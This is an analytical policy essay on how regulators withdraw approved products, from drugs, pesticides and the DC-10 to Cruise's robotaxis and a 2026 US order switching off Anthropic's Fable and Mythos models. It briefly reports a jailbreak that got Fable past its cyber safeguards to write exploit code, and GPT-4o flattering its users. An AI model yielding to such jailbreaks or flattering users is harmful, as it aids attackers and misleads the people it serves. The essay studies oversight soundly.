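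The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. According to the FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024), the agency approved it in February 2021 after a trial with no comparison group. Results from the required follow-up trial arrived ten weeks later. Median survival was about five months shorter on Pepaxto than on another treatment. The estimated risk of death was 10% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 44% higher, so the trial had not proved that Pepaxto shortened lives. Under the accelerated pathway, the FDA could withdraw approval without that proof because the company had failed to confirm a benefit.

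In *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) count about seven months from proposal to withdrawal for Pepaxto, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin. Peter Marks, who decided the Pepaxto appeal and ran a different FDA centre, told Pink Sheet that it helped to have clear expectations, a clear decision-maker and no second hearing to prepare for.

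The comparison makes the new law look more effective than it is. The FDA's outside advisers had met about Pepaxto ten months before the proposal, so the seven months do not include that step. The company had also asked the FDA to withdraw the approval in October 2021, then changed its mind in January 2022. It took two years and nine months to get from the trial results to the final decision. The law sets no deadline for making a proposal or for deciding an appeal. The old procedure took 11 months for Avastin, so it did not have to be as slow as it was for Makena.

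### The DC-10: suspension in 12 days

On 25 May 1979 a DC-10, a large three-engined airliner, lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. It crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

The FAA started with partial measures. It ordered airlines to inspect the pylons, which attach the engines to the wings, and grounded American DC-10s until thorough inspections were complete. Investigators then found that some airlines had been using a forklift to remove each engine and pylon as one piece, a shortcut that could crack the mounting. The FAA grounded only the aircraft serviced this way. A passengers' association sued, and a judge ordered the FAA to ground every DC-10. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that the agency persuaded him to wait a day.

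That evening the FAA confirmed cracks in two more aircraft. Both had passed inspection, and at first it seemed that nobody had used a forklift on them. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, suspended the type certificate at 2:20 a.m. on 6 June. He said the cracks had moved him from a "high likelihood of no risk to a sufficient likelihood of risk". In the emergency order (FAA, 2022), he stated only that the aircraft "may not meet" the safety rules. The suspension would last until the FAA found that the aircraft met those rules.

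The suspension grounded 138 American DC-10s for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year old lessons for Boeing*. In July a judge ruled that he would lift it within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. A lawyer for the agency promised an appeal and said a separate order would keep the aircraft grounded in any case (Bloxham, 1979, *Blow to DC10 hopes*).

Suspending the whole fleet was reasonable given what Bond knew that night, though it may have been more than was needed. The first inspections had missed the cracks in those two aircraft, and another DC-10 had structural damage that the forklift shortcut apparently did not explain. After reviewing the maintenance records, the FAA decided that faulty maintenance had caused the cracks after all, which suggests that grounding only the badly serviced aircraft might have been enough.

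European regulators suspended their own DC-10s soon after the FAA did, agreed on a special inspection programme, and began returning the aircraft to service on 19 June, but the FAA barred them from American airspace until 13 July. Judge Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, held that the ban was unlawful because the United States had agreed by treaty to recognise other countries' airworthiness certificates if they met minimum international standards. The ruling came after airlines had already borne the cost of the ban, with Air New Zealand alone losing $7.5 million by 10 July 1979, according to *DC 10 ban may be lifted today* (The Press, 1979).

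### Phenformin: a danger that was "imminent" but not new

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes, but it could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing it from the market. Norway and Canada had already ended its ordinary sale.

The following April, an American consumer group petitioned the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, the cabinet member above the FDA, to suspend the drug. The law allowed the Secretary to suspend an approval before any hearing if he found an "imminent hazard", but he had to make the decision himself. No Secretary had ever used this power. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, and the Secretary suspended the approval on 25 July.

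Doctors and patients sued, arguing that a danger known for years could not be imminent. Judge Corcoran disagreed in *Memorandum and Order*, holding that a danger was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could finish. FDA staff had estimated that this process would take another 6 to 12 months, during which phenformin would kill between 10 and 700 people. The range was wide because nobody knew how often the reaction occurred, but even this uncertain estimate supported the decision.

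The Secretary also allowed 90 days for patients to change treatment, and arranged limited access for the few for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risk. FDA staff estimated that phenformin caused four to 60 deaths a month. At that rate, 12 to 180 people would have died if everyone had kept taking it for those 90 days, though use presumably fell once the order was public. An immediate ban would have saved some of these patients but could have left others with uncontrolled diabetes.

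The decision to suspend phenformin later helped keep the painkiller phenylbutazone on sale. The estimated death rate from the blood disorders phenylbutazone caused was below the range that had justified suspending phenformin, so a later Secretary found no imminent hazard, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

### DCPA: an emergency after a decade of requests

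Farmers used the weedkiller DCPA, or Dacthal, on crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 the EPA ordered AMVAC, the only manufacturer of DCPA, to supply more than 20 studies, including one on the thyroid that was due by January 2016. AMVAC did not submit that study until August 2022, four months after the EPA gave notice that it would suspend the product over missing data.

The study led the EPA to conclude in May 2023 that DCPA could harm unborn babies by changing their thyroid hormone levels. Some pregnant women who handled it could receive four to 20 times the exposure the agency considered safe. Labels set a 12-hour wait before workers could enter treated fields, but for many crops and tasks the danger lasted 25 days or more. On 6 August 2024 the EPA immediately suspended every DCPA product, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. EPA (2024) explains that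 ordinary cancellation can take several years if the manufacturer contests it.

AMVAC then chose to cancel its remaining products, and the EPA issued the final order on 23 October. This order did cover products already sold, and it barred anyone from using up old stock. AMVAC had set up a return programme that reimbursed customers for unopened containers, and the EPA invited users with remaining losses to claim compensation under the pesticide statute.

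The emergency order took effect within a day, but it came 15 months after the EPA's assessment and eight and a half years after the thyroid study was due. The European Union had ended its approval of DCPA in 2009. AMVAC caused much of the American delay, and the EPA added to it by waiting until 2022 to threaten a suspension over the missing data. The threat appears to have worked quickly, which suggests the agency could have had the study years earlier.

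### Expiry and renewal in Europe

In Europe, a medicine's first approval lasts five years. To renew it, the company must show that the benefits still outweigh the risks, and the renewed approval normally has no end date. Regulators seldom refuse renewal. In 2023 the European Commission proposed abolishing the renewal requirement for most medicines, which suggests that officials saw little value in it.

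A conditional approval, roughly Europe's counterpart to accelerated approval, lasts one year at a time, but a product can stay on sale while regulators argue about its renewal. In September 2023, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended that the European Commission not renew the approval of Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, because its benefit remained unconfirmed. The approval ended 18 months later, in March 2025, after two re-examinations and a request from the Commission to look at the evidence again.

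The EU approves the active substances in pesticides for up to ten years at first, and usually for up to 15 on renewal. Refusals are more common here. The EU declined to renew its approvals of the fungicides chlorothalonil in 2019 and mancozeb in 2020. It also refused to renew chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, in January 2020, after its food safety agency raised concerns about damage to children's developing brains. Users had only a few months to finish their stocks.

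But chlorpyrifos's approval was due to expire in 2016. The Commission extends an approval when the review runs late through no fault of the applicant, and it had extended this one repeatedly. The approval of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, was originally due to expire in 2012 and was first renewed in 2017. Expiry puts the burden of proof on the company, as it did when Volkswagen needed new emissions certificates, but that helps much less if the approval continues until the regulator is ready to decide.

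Counts of refusals would understate the effect of renewal, because a company may let an approval lapse when it expects a refusal or when the new studies would cost more than the product earns. These lapses remove some dangerous products, but also some useful ones that sell too little to justify the studies.

Congress considered expiry dates for American drug approvals too. Citeline's *US FDA Accelerated Approvals Could Expire Under New Legislation* describes a bill from early 2022 that set deadlines for confirmatory trials but left companies a large loophole. The law Congress passed that December made withdrawal easier instead.

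### What goes with speed, and what it costs

| Case | Warning | Official action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Crash, 25 May 1979 | Suspension, 6 June 1979 | 12 days |
| Phenformin | Advisers' vote, October 1976 | Suspension, July 1977 | About 9 months |
| DCPA | Thyroid study, August 2022 | Emergency suspension, August 2024 | 2 years |
| Pepaxto | Trial results, May 2021 | Revocation, February 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
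| Makena | Trial results, 2019 | Revocation, April 2023 | About 4 years |

Five cases can't establish what makes withdrawal fast, because they differ in the kind of danger and in how early it was known or could have been. Doctors knew about phenformin's danger well before the advisers voted, and the EPA could have had DCPA's thyroid study in 2016. Regulators have to respond within days when an airliner loses an engine and 273 people die, whatever the law requires, but they don't have to respond that quickly to a drug that fails to prevent premature births.

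Still, the three fastest actions all used a power to suspend before the proof was complete. Suspension can be justified even when a product is probably safe. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, would kill 50 people during a year of hearings. Suppose also that suspending it would cause five deaths among patients who lose their treatment. Leaving it on sale would cause 15 deaths on average, so suspension is better, even though it would turn out to be a mistake seven times out of ten.

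Those mistakes harm patients left without their medicine, stranded passengers and companies that did nothing wrong. Foreign airlines also lost weeks of business under the DC-10 order, a ban that was partly unlawful. The leukaemia drug Iclusig had to return to the market because some patients needed it. Officials who expect to take the blame for such mistakes may leave the power unused, as the EPA did for almost 40 years.

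When a trigger for withdrawal is set in advance, the regulator doesn't have to prove harm. A failed trial was enough for Makena and Pepaxto. Makena's withdrawal was still the slowest of the five because the company, Covis, could contest what should follow from the failure, so a trigger seems to need a quick procedure for acting on it. A rigid trigger would also revoke the approval of a good drug whose second trial was badly designed, which is how Covis described Makena.

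Someone other than the original reviewers made the final decision on both Makena and Pepaxto, and the Secretary rather than the FDA suspended phenformin. A new decision-maker may find it easier to admit that an approval no longer holds, but isn't guaranteed to act quickly, because they have to learn the case and the parties have to present it again. The head of the FAA suspended the DC-10 within 12 days, although his own agency had certified it.

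Foreign regulators can act first if they have their own powers and evidence. The Secretary cited Norway and Canada when he suspended phenformin, and in 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after other countries had. But the American decision on DCPA came 15 years after Europe's. The first country to act may also be wrong, and others that follow it without checking the evidence would repeat the mistake.

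## Withdrawing an AI system from use

A developer can switch off a hosted AI model for everyone within hours, because the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents and people use it over the internet. No stock remains in circulation, as doses of Makena did when the FDA ended the drug's approval.

The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, and cloud companies can stop offering the model, but anyone who has a copy can keep running it. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain such a model after publication.

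Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $10 million of damage a month and take six months to discover. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off on discovery, the expected damage is $3 million. If the developer publishes the weights and people use copies for five years, the expected damage is $30 million. Outside researchers can examine published weights more closely and may find the flaw sooner, but finding it doesn't remove the copies. An approver should therefore want stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before the developer offers the same model as a service.

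### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a human driver, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to charge fares at any time of day (CPUC, 2023).

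On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, so that record was very little evidence about what a car would do after hitting someone.

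Cruise met DMV officials the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state, but nobody from the company mentioned it at the meeting. Cruise staff said they had played the full 45-second video, though a bad internet connection may have disrupted it. But California DMV (2023) said in its suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October.

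Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. City transport, police and fire officials had watched the same video on 3 October without technical problems. One of them quickly asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

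On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended two permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two legal grounds for each:

- **Carrying the public:** the cars were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- **Driverless testing:** Cruise's acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and safety required an immediate suspension.

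Under *Section 228.20* of the California Code of Regulations, the DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before it suspends a permit to carry the public, but these grounds let it act at once. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the request would not pause the suspension. It could still test cars with a safety driver on board. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the dragging, show that it had tested a fix, and say why it had not shared complete data at first.

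Cruise's cars shared the same software, so a dangerous response by one car gave the DMV reason to doubt the others. The DMV did not have to estimate how often such a crash would happen, which the FAA had done for the 737 MAX. Cruise's silence was a separate reason for doubt, because the DMV could not judge the cars' safety without accurate reports.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported. Much of its senior leadership left, and it dismissed nearly a quarter of its employees. The utilities commission fined it $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, because two of its written reports had left out the dragging.

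That November, Cruise admitted giving the agency a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion. In December, GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and cost of expanding (Fortune, 2024). The suspension can't have helped the business, but GM did not give it as the reason.

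Cruise's permits probably did little to delay recognition of this danger. The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full video, and most of the earlier delay came from what Cruise left out. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that the company's worst conduct was towards the public, because it told reporters about the other driver and deliberately never corrected its incomplete account. He also objects to reducing the crash to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the human driver who hit her first.

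### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that were using it to secure software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

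| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals |
| 12 June, by midnight | Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The department lets a group of US organisations use Mythos again |
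| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The shutdown took less than seven hours, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations were in the first group to get Mythos back.

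The government did not publish its reasons. The best account of them, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and used export controls only after it refused. If he was right, there was a good case for acting within hours, because attackers could have started using the same technique at any time.

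Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, removing Fable took little away from attackers. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, though a security researcher who read the findings also thought they showed ordinary defensive work.

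The government's demand for a fix looks more reasonable than the shutdown. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

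### A power without a stated standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department had a plausible legal basis. American export rules count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence.

He argues that these rules fit model weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the fault. The department could argue that some of the model's answers are also controlled technology. To justify banning every foreigner from every use, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

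Rozenshtein mainly objects that no rule set out how dangerous a model had to be before the government could restrict it, or what its developer had to do to have the restriction lifted. He called the order "a standardless export letter". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Without a standard, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions.

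The published letter did not settle these doubts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The department also did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay argues that a chat with a hosted model is hard to call an export, since regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

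### Whether the order reversed an approval

The California DMV suspended permits that Cruise held. Fable and Mythos had no official approval to suspend, and the executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models. The Commerce Department therefore created a licence requirement for products that had not needed a licence when they went on sale.

The government had, however, helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release and had not stopped the launch. Customers could easily have taken this to mean that Fable had passed, and for them the government's later action had the same effect as a suspension. The research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The case is good evidence of how fast a government can get a hosted model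 switched off, but much weaker evidence of whether officials would quickly reverse their own approval, because nobody had to admit that an earlier decision was wrong.

Cruise also had a right to a hearing because it held a permit under published rules, and Anthropic had no such permit. The bills now before Congress would give the US government explicit power to block a model.

### What the EU can withdraw

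The EU's AI Act sets out a procedure in advance. Article 79 deals with AI systems that present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it works in four steps:

1. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days.
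3. If the company does not act, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Other EU countries and the European Commission usually have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure stands and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides.

Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also covers systems already in use, and the Act defines it to include disabling them, which suits hosted software.

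Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. A company therefore can't answer a warning by pointing to its CE mark. This is almost the reverse of the American rule in *Durnell*, where the approved label defeated the claim. Officials also don't have to find that the original assessment was wrong, which could make them more willing to act.

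General-purpose models have a separate procedure. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

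The powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 79 and 82 formally took effect on the same day, but Article 82 will apply to almost nothing until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems begin. Article 79 is useful mainly against systems the Act bans outright, such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm, and against risky systems that break the Act's transparency rules. No EU power can retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

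### Dependence and the retirement of GPT-4o

People who depend on an AI system may fight to keep it when its developer wants to replace it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warm manner or thought of it as a friend. About a day later OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

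OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, giving two weeks' notice on 29 January. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users again organised petitions and protests, but this time OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. The notice may have helped, or most of the people who objected the previous August may have moved on.

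OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o were product decisions, and no regulator had found the model unsafe. But families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, and critics had long complained that it flattered its users. Some of the qualities that worried critics also made people attached to it. If a regulator wanted to withdraw such a model, the strongest objections might come from the people the model affected most.

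Organisations also depend on models. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the export order ended that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Security teams that used the model to find flaws in their own software also lost it. Sudden withdrawal can therefore create its own danger, and the more organisations depend on a system, the more evidence officials are likely to want before withdrawing it.

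### Preset triggers

Regulators could agree with a company in advance on what would require it to cut back. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on its safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to shrink its operations. The agency and Cruise were to agree on the measurements, but Cruise chose which results would require a cut. GM ended the taxi business less than three months after the order, so the arrangement was never really tested.

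A withdrawal trigger can also miss a serious danger. A trigger based on pedestrian injuries per mile would probably not have stopped Cruise in October 2023, because the company had only one such injury in five million miles. A better set of triggers would include a single severe software failure and any failure to report one.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks of AI models. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. The scale would let both sides describe jailbreaks in the same terms, but Anthropic has not proposed a score at which a government should withdraw a model. A developer shouldn't be the only one scoring its own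 product. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable's old and new safeguards, would be a more credible judge.

### Staged restrictions and fallback models

A regulator that can only leave a system alone or shut it down may wait too long to act. California changed its rules in April 2026 so that the DMV can limit an autonomous vehicle company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). When it proposed the change, California DMV (2025) explained that some incidents do not justify a full suspension.

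A limit on the use of an AI system has to address the system's actual fault. In August 2023, after a Cruise driverless car collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. This reduced the chance of a crash, but each remaining car still had the same software as the one that dragged a pedestrian in October.

The company must also be able to enforce the limit. The June order was written as a partial restriction, but it became a total one because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Switching off one tool, or limiting access to organisations the developer has already checked, would be more practical. Mythos returned this way on 26 June, to a named list of organisations, but the list left out defenders in allied countries.

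A fallback model lets people keep working while the developer repairs the faulty one. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and restored the previous version within days. The update was so new that few people had probably come to depend on it. During the June shutdown, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable now sends requests blocked by its filters to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8.

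However, the fallback model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so if that ability had been the real danger, moving users to Opus would not have removed it. Hospitals and other critical users would also need to test their software with the fallback model before an emergency, because a program written for one model may fail with another.

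### Public reasons and a right of appeal

The DMV published its legal grounds on the day it suspended Cruise, so anyone could check the decision against the rules. It also told the company what it had to do to return. The Commerce Department's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company needs those details to fix a fault efficiently.

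A government that orders an AI system withdrawn has a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. It could still publish the legal basis, the type of danger, the standard it applied and the conditions for lifting the order, and give the technical details to the developer in private.

EU law already requires an authority to give the company its exact grounds and tell it how to appeal. The authority must normally also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting, but it can skip this in an emergency. Developers of general-purpose models have these rights too. The law does not require the authority to publish its reasons.

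Pausing the order during an appeal would give up the main advantage of a hosted model, which is that the developer can switch it off at once. California's rule, which keeps the suspension in force while the company argues its case, is better for urgent dangers. It needs a deadline for the decision, because a developer can lose most of its customers in a few months even if it eventually wins the appeal.
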